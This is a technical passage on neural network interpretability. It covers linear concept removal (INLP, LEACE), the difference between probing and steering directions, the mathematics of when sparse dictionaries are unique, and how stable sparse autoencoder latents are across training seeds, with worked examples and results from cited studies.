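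The average activation vectors of positive and negative reviews differ only in the first neuron, so the mean difference lies along (1, 0). Removing this direction leaves N alone, and the sentiment is gone in one step. LEACE, a method from 2023, also needs just one step but changes the activations less. If δ is the mean difference and w the best linear classifier's direction, LEACE computes

x′ = x − δ (wᵀx)/(wᵀδ)

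It uses w to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along δ. In the example, this turns (S + N, N) into (N, N).

| What is removed | What remains | Best accuracy on the sign of S |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S + N and N | 100% |
| The classifier's direction, (1, −1) | S + 2N | 65% |
| The mean difference, (1, 0) | N | 50% |
| The sentiment component, using LEACE | N and N | 50% |

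If the second neuron's output had not been mixed into the first, the activations would have been (S, N), and INLP would have stopped after one removal. Both versions contain the same information, and a linear map converts between them. In another example, Jin and colleagues used an eight-dimensional space and a concept that takes two numbers to specify. With undistorted axes, removing one direction at a time took two steps. They then stretched the space unevenly in 200 ways, none of which lost information, and removal took eight steps every time. A variant that adjusts for the covariance of the activations always took two.

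INLP's count can also be too low. Suppose a network stores two copies of the sentiment, in two neurons with outputs S + e₁ and S + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors of the same size. The best classifier adds the two outputs, so its direction is (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only their difference, e₁ − e₂, which contains no information about sentiment. INLP would then stop after one removal, even though the network stores the concept twice.

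LEACE removes a concept in one step by making the average activation vector the same for both classes. This prevents any linear classifier from telling the classes apart, but a nonlinear one may still succeed. For example, neutral reviews might score near zero along some direction, while opinionated reviews score either strongly positive or strongly negative. The averages can be equal, but two ReLU neurons could still separate the classes. In practice, linear removal often works well even against nonlinear classifiers, according to *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024). Researchers also have to test removal on new examples, because a linear classifier trained on the examples used to equalize the averages is bound to fail.

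In amnesic probing, researchers remove a concept and check whether the model's predictions change, to find out whether the model relies on that concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that such tests can mislead. In the two-neuron example, for instance, removing (1, −1) leaves only S + 2N, so later layers can no longer read the formality exactly either. The model's predictions might then change because it relied on formality, even if it never used the sentiment.

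### Why reading and changing need different directions

The same two-neuron example shows that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Adding t to the first neuron, a push along (1, 0), raises a review's sentiment by t and leaves its formality unchanged. Pushing by (t, −t), along the classifier's direction, raises the sentiment by 2t but also lowers the formality by t.

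Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use a general form of this argument for vision networks. They write an activation vector as

x = αs + βd

where s is the direction that carries the concept, α is how strongly the concept is present, and d is a "distractor" that carries something unrelated. To read α, one needs a direction w with wᵀd = 0 and wᵀs = 1, so that wᵀx = α. The reading direction w must therefore be perpendicular to the distractor, and it coincides with s only if s happens to be perpendicular to the distractor as well. In the example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1).

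With the reading direction in hand, one can estimate the other from data. If z = wᵀx is the reading, then

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

which measures how much each part of the activation vector changes, on average, when the reading rises by one unit. The encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent can differ for the same reason.

The angle between the two directions can be large. If the first neuron's output were S + 3N, the reading direction would be (1, −3), and its cosine with (1, 0) would be only 0.32. Someone who compared the two directions might well conclude that they were different features.

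### Probing and steering in three language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness examples were correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the sentiment examples were Yelp reviews. For each concept and model, they built a series of directions

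w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

where δ is again the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is small, the direction avoids variation that has nothing to do with the concept, as a good probe should. When λ is very large, it becomes the mean difference.

A longer steering vector usually has more effect on all of the model's predictions, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They scored each probe by how often it gave a higher value to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it, where 50% is chance.

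The best probes scored 96–98%, while the mean difference scored 60–89%. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the models' preference for the true answer. When the researchers varied the layer, the best probe and the best steering direction also differed in 59 of 60 combinations.

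This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but it does not mean that the model stores two copies of the concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested the prediction that a direction steers only through its component along the mean difference. Within each series of 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. This would explain why the probes steered weakly, since the directions at the probe end of the series had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the predicted and measured effects also largely matched in size, as expected if many directions work by containing different amounts of a single one.

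The prediction was less accurate for sentiment. One intermediate direction had 1.51 times the effect of the mean difference in Qwen, against a predicted 1.19, and 1.29 times in LLaMA, against a predicted 1.12. So the part of that direction perpendicular to the mean difference also changed the sentiment. There could be a second route, or the measured mean difference might not be quite the right direction for steering. The main experiment applied the probes to the opening of a review, but steered on a much shorter extract followed by "Overall, the experience was".

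When the two researchers used the same text for both, the advantage of the best intermediate direction over the mean difference disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Most of the apparent second route therefore probably came from using different texts, although this does not explain the advantage that remained in Qwen.

The distinction also matters for claims that separately trained models share features. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activation spaces of their models, using only neutral text, and used the maps to transfer each direction from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well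 than neutral text. The 12 cases also come from only three models.

### When several directions really are copies

Two parts of a network are semantically redundant if they respond to the same property of the input, and functionally redundant if later layers can use either for the same job. For example, a model might have two directions that represent whether a noun is plural, but use one to choose the verb form and the other to choose a pronoun. The directions would have the same label but would not be functionally redundant, because removing one would cause mistakes in verbs and removing the other would cause mistakes in pronouns.

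Methods that label parts of a network by the inputs that activate them can detect when two parts respond to similar inputs, but not whether they have the same effect on the output. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe what a neuron in a vision model responds to by collecting the image patches that activate it most and averaging the vectors that a second model, such as CLIP, produces for them. They use separate relevance scores to estimate how much the neuron contributes to each prediction. Two neurons could have nearly identical descriptions but contribute to different predictions.

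A concept may also be spread across several parts of a network that each hold different information about it. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained classifiers for over a thousand visual concepts on the outputs of filters in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Combining filters usually worked better than using the best single one, and for most categories of concept, accuracy kept improving until the classifier had about 50 filters. Exact copies of a filter would not have helped, because they add no information. Many filters also contributed to more than one concept, much as several features share two neurons in the pentagon.

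Showing that a model stores a concept redundantly requires finding two directions that both vary with the concept on ordinary inputs and each carry it when the other is held fixed. Functional redundancy also requires that later layers can do the same job with either direction. Two SAE latents with the same label are not enough evidence, because they might be near-copies that appear only in a large dictionary, or cover neighbouring parts of the same curve.

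The 800 code vectors have not passed the first of these tests, because their effects come from activations that a researcher imposed on the model. The averaging results and the agreement at layer 16 suggest that many inputs produce one effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath's results with random additions could come from a single effective direction and many others that have little effect on later layers. INLP's count is not a reliable measure of copies, since it can be high when there are none and low when there are two. The sentiment result in Qwen is the best candidate for a second route, because it remained when the texts matched. But it concerns one model's response to imposed changes in its activations, so it does not yet show that Qwen stores sentiment twice.

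## Why one set of activations allows several sparse dictionaries

An SAE may reconstruct every activation vector perfectly from a few latents and still be only one of several equally good solutions, which differ in their directions or weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against treating an SAE as a way to reveal a unique feature basis.

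Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians studied when such answers are unique. They call the directions in a dictionary atoms, which usually have length 1, and the list of weights for one vector its code.

### Three atoms in a plane

Take three atoms at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°:

a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (0.5, 0.866),  a₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

Two codes rebuild the vector x = (1.5, 0.866) exactly:

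x = a₁ + a₂

x = 2a₁ + a₃

Each code uses two atoms, so we can't choose between them by counting active atoms. We can switch from one code to the other by replacing a₂ with a₁ + a₃, which equals it. If we allow negative weights, 2a₂ − a₃ is a third code.

The L1 penalty does separate them, because the absolute weights add up to 2 for the first code and 3 for each of the others. An SAE with this penalty would therefore select a₁ + a₂. But this selection depends only on the geometry of the atoms, since the L1 penalty is lowest for the code that uses the two atoms on either side of the vector. If the network had produced x by adding 2a₁ and a₃, the SAE would select the wrong code. Similarly, if the network has features only at 0° and 120°, and both are active at strength 1, their sum is exactly a₂. The code with the lowest penalty then contains a₂ alone, much as A and C together produced B on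 the pentagon.

The reconstruction error does not reveal that several codes are possible, because they all reconstruct the same vector. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) points out that someone who only wants to recover a signal need not care which code is right. The choice matters for interpretability researchers because they interpret the code itself.

### When a known dictionary allows only one code

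In the plane, we cannot determine the code even though we know the dictionary. Three properties of a dictionary help us tell when this can happen.

The *spark* is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they can be combined with nonzero weights to give zero. In the plane, a₁ − a₂ + a₃ = 0 and no two atoms are dependent, so the spark is 3. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that if a code has fewer than spark/2 active atoms, every other code for the same vector has more. To see why, suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most k active atoms, rebuild the same vector. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero weights. If 2k is less than the spark, the atoms with those weights are linearly independent, so z = z′. In the plane, this result covers codes with one active atom but not two.

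In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, and a random dictionary almost certainly reaches that value. Codes with up to 384 active atoms would then be unique, and SAEs typically use far fewer. But computing the spark is NP-hard, as Zhang and Ge (2024) note in *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases*. The spark also doesn't measure near-dependence. Two atoms 1° apart are independent, yet swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction by less than 2% of the atom's weight, which is easily lost in an SAE's ordinary error.

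*Mutual coherence*, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms, and it is easy to compute. If s atoms with weights v add up to zero, the others must cancel the atom with the largest weight, vᵢ. Each of them contributes at most μ|vᵢ| along its direction, so there must be at least 1/μ of them. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the plane, μ is 0.5, which again guarantees uniqueness only for one-atom codes. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1. The three atoms are a counterexample because they meet this condition for k = 2, but their two-atom codes are not unique.

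Coherence is easy to compute, but it guarantees that a sparse code is unique only when few atoms are active. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms even in the best possible dictionary. In a random dictionary of that size, μ is around 0.19, and the guarantee covers only three. According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), nobody can improve this limit for all dictionaries and codes. For randomly chosen atoms with random weights, however, another equally sparse code is unlikely even when the number of active atoms is far above the limit. An SAE that fails the coherence test may therefore still have unique codes for most inputs.

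The *restricted isometry property* deals with errors as well. A dictionary has it at level δ, with δ below 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero weights. Any 2k atoms then behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If two codes with at most k active atoms each rebuild x to within an error ε, the difference between them is limited:

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

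In the plane, δ is 0.5 for any pair of atoms, so one-atom codes are stable under small errors. With all three atoms, the lower bound fails completely because a₁ − a₂ + a₃ is zero. Nobody can check this property directly on a large dictionary, because with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to test.

### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to learn its dictionary, which creates a separate kind of ambiguity. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, derived conditions that rule it out. They assume that a dictionary with a spark above 2k produced the data exactly, using at most k atoms per sample. With enough varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that also rebuilds the data with at most k atoms per sample must match the original except for the order and scale of its atoms, whichever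 algorithm finds it.

The idea is easiest to see with two active atoms per input. Activations for inputs with only "French" and "legal text" active lie in one plane, and those for inputs with only "French" and "cooking" active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the "French" direction. The data can therefore determine this direction even if "French" never occurs alone.

Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples from each possible set of k atoms are enough. That is 3 × 45 = 135 samples for ten atoms used in pairs, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 atoms used 40 at a time. Fewer samples might also be enough, but no real dataset is close to that size. The assumption of noiseless data is less of an obstacle, since *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to data with a small amount of noise.

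The argument breaks down when one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose the network has an "animal" direction a and a "dog" direction d, and that "dog" is never active without "animal". An identity that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows the result. For strengths p and q and any λ ≥ 0,

p·a + q·d = (p + λq)·a + q·(d − λa)

The right-hand side replaces the "dog" direction with d − λa. It uses as many atoms as the left-hand side, and each is active on the same inputs, so we can't determine λ from the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Every set of active features that includes "dog" also includes "animal", so no intersection of the planes these sets span isolates "dog". The label "dog" would fit the latent equally well for a range of directions, but steering with those directions could have different effects.

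### The same dictionary with different codes

Researchers usually compare SAEs by matching their decoder directions, but even a perfect match does not guarantee that two SAEs activate the same latents on every input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, whenever a continuous encoder uses at most k latents, another such encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

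The proof constructs one of these dictionaries. It starts with k perpendicular atoms and adds two more in the plane of the last two. All the remaining atoms lie in the space that the first k span. Every reconstruction is then in this k-dimensional space and can be written either with all k perpendicular atoms or with the added pair in place of the last two. Whatever code an encoder produces, at least one of these two codes is different and equally accurate.

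Nelson and colleagues present this theorem as theoretical support for the view that SAEs are highly unstable, but it proves only that dictionaries can agree while their codes disagree. It doesn't prove that training produces dictionaries like the one in the proof. A dictionary confined to 40 dimensions would reconstruct 768-dimensional activations well only if the activations varied in little more than 40 dimensions.

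They also name three obstacles in trained SAEs. First, ReLU and TopK allow only positive weights, so a dictionary often contains both an atom and its near-opposite, which have an absolute cosine close to 1. Second, ordinary training doesn't ensure that atoms used together are far from dependent. Third, the encoder is little more than one matrix multiplication, which may be too crude to find the best code even for a good dictionary.

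Nelson and colleagues address each obstacle with a separate change. The first is AbsTopK, from Zhu and colleagues, which keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second is a penalty that pushes atoms used together towards right angles to each other. The third is an encoder that refines its code over five steps. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE with the first two changes an identifiable SAE (iSAE), and one with all three iSAE-ME.

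### Testing only the combinations that occur

The penalty relies on a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. Instead of all possible sets of 2k atoms, this approximate version covers only the union of the active sets of two inputs that actually occur. For such a set S, Nelson and colleagues measure

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the atoms in S. Perpendicular atoms give eigenvalues of 1 and R = 0. The three atoms in the plane give 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so R is 0.5. Because R is an average, it can miss the worst case. Among 80 atoms, one exact dependence adds only about 0.0125.

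The researchers prove that if two SAEs both have this property and reconstruct every input accurately enough, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, up to order and sign. The theorem also requires varied data. In particular, for each atom, some pair of active sets must share only that atom, so that their intersection isolates it, as with the two "French" planes. After the paper was accepted, the researchers verified the proof by computer and found that their assumption about variation in the weights was too weak, so they replaced it with a stronger one.

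"Accurately enough" is very demanding. Even if the atoms used together were exactly perpendicular, the theorem would require

ε ≤ ζ / (24√k)

where ε is the largest error on any input and ζ measures how varied the codes are. For inputs of length 1, as in their experiments, ζ can be at most about 1, so with k = 40 the limit is about 0.007. Their most accurate SAE on language-model activations had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38. This is more than fifty times the limit, so the theorem does not apply to any of the SAEs they trained on real activations.

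### How much stability improved

Nelson and colleagues trained each SAE design several times with different seeds, on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The code difference is the distance between the two codes relative to their average length. The last column is the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions.

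| Activations | Design | Squared error | Overlap | Code difference | Direction cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.862 |
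| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.807 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical Pythia input. With AbsTopK, which allows negative weights, they shared about 31. This was the most useful change on Pythia. Adding the isometry penalty reversed some of that gain, but the penalty helped on DINOv2.

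No design improved on TopK on every measure. AbsTopK and iSAE were more stable but had higher reconstruction error. iSAE-ME had the lowest error on both models, but its directions and its choice of active latents agreed less than TopK's. Its only stability improvement over TopK was in code difference on Pythia, so the paper's claim of lower reconstruction error together with improved stability holds on real activations only for that measure and model.

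The results were much better on synthetic data, which the researchers generated without noise from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Independent runs of iSAE-ME had an overlap of 0.997 and a direction cosine of 0.999, against 0.113 and 0.606 for TopK. Part of this gap came from the test's design. The true weights were negative as often as positive, so TopK would have needed about 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every atom, and it had 4,096. Still, the iSAE-ME result shows that runs can agree almost perfectly when a sparse dictionary generated the data. They agreed even though the typical error, about 0.03, was above the theorem's limit, so the limit is stricter than necessary.

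Nelson and colleagues think this did not carry over to real activations mainly because training is difficult, and add that the dictionaries may be too small. Another possibility is that the activations are not sums of a few fixed atoms. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. But they make a weak encoder less likely to be the main cause, because replacing the SAEs' encoders with a slower search for codes, using the same learned dictionaries, reduced the overlap between runs in every case.

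### When a rival dictionary has to be less efficient

Peng and colleagues instead assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, and then ask how different a rival description could be. They postulate a dictionary of M atoms such that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K of them with positive weights. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for sets of 2K atoms. When K is 2, this rules out dictionaries like the three atoms in the plane.

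The features must also combine freely, a condition called K-richness. For every set of K atoms, there must be possible inputs that use them in varied enough proportions. If K is 2, for example, "French" and "legal text" must occur together in infinitely many ratios. The condition would fail if they occurred only in the ratios 1:1 and 2:1.

Now take a rival dictionary with m atoms that also describes every activation vector exactly, uses at most k atoms at a time and satisfies the same isometry condition for 2k atoms. Peng and colleagues prove three things about it:

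- It cannot have k below K.
- If m = M and k = K, it is the original dictionary in a different order.
- If m is below M, then k is at least 2K.

The proof again starts with intersections. Because of richness, the space spanned by any K original atoms must lie within the space spanned by some k rival atoms. The first space has K dimensions, so k cannot be smaller than K. If k equals K, the two spaces are the same, and intersecting such spaces isolates the original atoms one by one. A larger rival dictionary with k = K must therefore contain all the original atoms, and it never uses the rest.

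When the rival dictionary is smaller, the proof links each original atom to the rival atoms needed to build it. Any group of up to 2K original atoms is independent, so the group links to at least as many rival atoms. Any K original atoms can be built from a single set of k rival atoms. If k were below 2K, these two facts would mean that every original atom could be matched with a different rival atom. The rival dictionary would then have at least M atoms and would not be smaller, so k must be at least 2K.

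Peng and colleagues illustrate this with vocabularies. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". On most days they could then use one word instead of two, but to describe a tree on its own they would need an awkward combination such as "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk".

For smaller rivals, the penalty is usually much greater than a factor of two. For almost every choice of the original directions in d dimensions, a rival with more than d atoms needs

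k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

In 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary just 10% smaller than the original would need at least 411 atoms on some input.

A rival dictionary of the same size is much harder to rule out, because it may need only one extra atom per input. Let t be the "tree" direction and s the "sidewalk" direction, and replace s with w = s − t, scaled to length 1. A sidewalk without a tree now takes two atoms, w and t, instead of one, and a sidewalk with a tree still takes two. The most complex inputs can therefore need K + 1 atoms instead of K. If K is 32, an SAE with k = 33 could reconstruct every input perfectly with either dictionary. Researchers choose k without knowing K, so they can easily set it too high for the theorem to guarantee a unique dictionary.

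### Which assumptions real activations meet

Exact reconstruction is the assumption that experiments contradict most plainly, since every SAE trained on a real network leaves some error. But the error could arise because the SAE is too small or badly trained, not because the assumption is wrong. Peng and colleagues take this view. They acknowledge that one might read their theorem as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. They answer that an undersized, approximate SAE should still recover the most common atoms.

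The assumption that at most K features are active on any input is harder to assess. A long legal contract may well involve more features than a single comma. If K has to cover the most complicated input, it could be large, and a larger K makes the isometry condition for 2K atoms harder to satisfy.

The isometry condition applies to the network's true atoms, which are unknown. Researchers can measure learned dictionaries instead, and these often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. Such pairs may be a side effect of allowing only positive weights, so they are weak evidence about the network. Related features such as "Paris" and "Lyon" might also have similar directions. If they do, codes become more sensitive to error, even though the atoms remain independent.

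The richness condition probably doesn't hold as stated. It requires every combination of K features to be possible, but a token cannot be both "Wednesday" and "Thursday", and nothing can be a dog without being an animal. The condition in Nelson and colleagues' theorem is weaker and allows features that exclude each other, as long as each one occurs with enough different combinations of other features. It still rules out "dog" and "animal", because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Many human concepts form such hierarchies. If networks represent them with one feature per level, the data do not fully determine the directions of the narrower features.

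SAEs may still agree despite these failures. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, and the synthetic experiment shows that runs can agree when one of them is not met. But because of these failures, researchers cannot cite the theorems as proof that an SAE has found a network's features.

### Why agreement between runs is not proof

Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features (Nelson and colleagues call it a "pre-requisite"), but it is not sufficient, because runs can also agree on something that the training objective imposes.

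Suppose the "animal" and "dog" features have perpendicular directions a and d, and both have strength 1 on every dog. The L1 penalty for a dog is 2 with separate atoms, but only √2, or about 1.41, with a single atom along a + d. An SAE with an L1 penalty would therefore learn a combined atom for dogs and use the "animal" atom only for other animals. Every well-trained run could learn this same dictionary, even though the network stores the two features separately.

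Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that the atoms of any optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. For two atoms at an angle θ, consider all the inputs on which the first is inactive. On those inputs, the quantity

(z₂ − z̄₂) / z̄₂

has to cover a range that includes −cos θ, where z₂ is the weight of the second atom and z̄₂ its average over all inputs. If "dog" is never active without "animal", then z₂ is always zero when "animal" is inactive, and the quantity is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. So no optimal L1 dictionary can contain separate "animal" and "dog" atoms of this kind. By contrast, features that vary independently and are often inactive satisfy the condition at any angle, which makes agreement on them less suspect.

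Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It returns the same directions every time, apart from sign, unless two have equal variance. But it cannot recover more features than there are dimensions, and it would miss features whose directions are not perpendicular. Its results are reproducible because of how the method is defined, so their reproducibility is not evidence about how a network stores features.

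Wang and colleagues compared agreement between SAEs with accuracy on artificial data, for which they knew the true atoms. They generated the data from 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some much more common than others. For standard SAEs, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.572 across seeds but only 0.479 with the true atoms. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups can reconstruct the data on their own. One version had slightly lower agreement across seeds, at 0.538, but slightly higher accuracy, at 0.502. Wang and colleagues' own design, which forces the latents into a strict order, scored highest on both, with 0.664 for agreement and 0.814 for accuracy. Agreement was a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy in this test. In a real language model, researchers can measure only agreement, because they don't know the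 true atoms.

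## What changes when only the random seed changes

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Changing only the seed therefore tests whether training recovers the same latents each time. Some disagreement is likely, because real activations probably don't meet the conditions that guarantee a unique dictionary.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A feedforward layer is the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. The SAEs had different random seeds but were trained with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under a strict matching rule, they shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30%.

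Most of the other latents were "orphans", paired with something almost unrelated. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of these orphans. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in detection scoring. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more of the runs had better labels on average, but a single run can evidently miss latents that people would find meaningful.

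Training SAEs with seven more seeds showed that some latents reappear much more often than others. About 35% of latents appeared in just one of the nine SAEs, compared with the roughly 1% expected if every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine and the rarest in only one, although many unmatched latents were active more often than some latents found in every run. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in unmatched latents as runs were added better than one that falls to zero, but nine runs give little evidence of where the decline would end.

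SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents shared. Those studies used the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and all trained on a billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took one SAE as an anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If latent i had a match in Xᵢ of them, its estimated reappearance probability is

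p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

They call a latent unstable if this probability is at most 0.05 (four matches or fewer) and stable if it is at least 0.95 (91 or more). The average probability was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% fell in between, so stability is partly a matter of degree.

The researchers then repeated the measurement with other designs and levels of sparsity. HierarchicalTopK, one of these designs, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

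| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
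| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much, because another table in the same paper gives different figures (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable) for what look like the same settings as the TopK row with 64 active latents.

In TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction across designs, since the L1 SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct worse than TopK at similar sparsity. Sparsity is part of the trade-off too, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs almost as well as TopK with 32, and its unstable share is about a ninth as large. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the explained variance of TopK with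 80, with a third of the unstable share.

L1 SAEs are probably stable across seeds partly because the L1 penalty breaks ties between codes that are equally good under TopK, as with the three atoms in a plane. This leaves fewer equally good solutions for runs to reach. But the penalty can also lead every run to the same wrong atom, as with "animal" and "dog", so agreement between runs doesn't make their shared solution more accurate.

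### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

The average reappearance probability of 75% is the expected share of latents with a match in one other run, so it is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. The 52% of latents that Gerasimov and colleagues call stable had to reappear in nearly all of 95 runs, which is a much harder test.

The matching rules also differ. Whether several latents can share a partner hardly matters, but it can matter a lot that Paulo and Belrose require both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that, in one set-up with images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder match with a cosine above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% met a rule like Paulo and Belrose's.

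Llama 3 8B is also far larger than GPT-2, and its SAEs had eight times as many latents. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds usually share more latents when the model is smaller, or when the model is the same but the dictionary is smaller. The type of layer probably doesn't explain the gap, because in their GPT-2 runs feedforward layers had more overlap than the residual stream. The two studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

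The percentage of shared latents thus depends on the whole set-up, including the matching rule. In all the studies, though, some latents in each dictionary reappear with nearly every seed and others almost never do.

### What the unstable latents do

Most unstable latents in GPT-2 are rarely active. On average, an unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for a stable one. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group gives about 3 unstable and 38 stable latents among the 64 active on a typical token.

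Stable and unstable latents also have different kinds of labels. Typical labels for unstable latents are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable latents include one for the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and one for words about peace and calm. Among latents with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 sorted 100 labels, half from each group, with 88% accuracy from the wording alone.

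To measure how much each group matters, the researchers removed latents at random from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. At the frequencies above, this removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones, which somewhat biases the comparison towards a larger effect for the unstable group. Even so, removing unstable latents changed the explained variance only slightly, while removing stable ones reduced it substantially. The same was true of GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put the reduced reconstruction back into the model.

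Most of what an SAE contributes on ordinary text therefore comes from latents that other runs would also find. But both measures are averages over many tokens, so a latent for words that begin with "Tor" could matter a great deal on those words and still barely affect the average. Unstable latents may therefore be important when looking for a rare behaviour.

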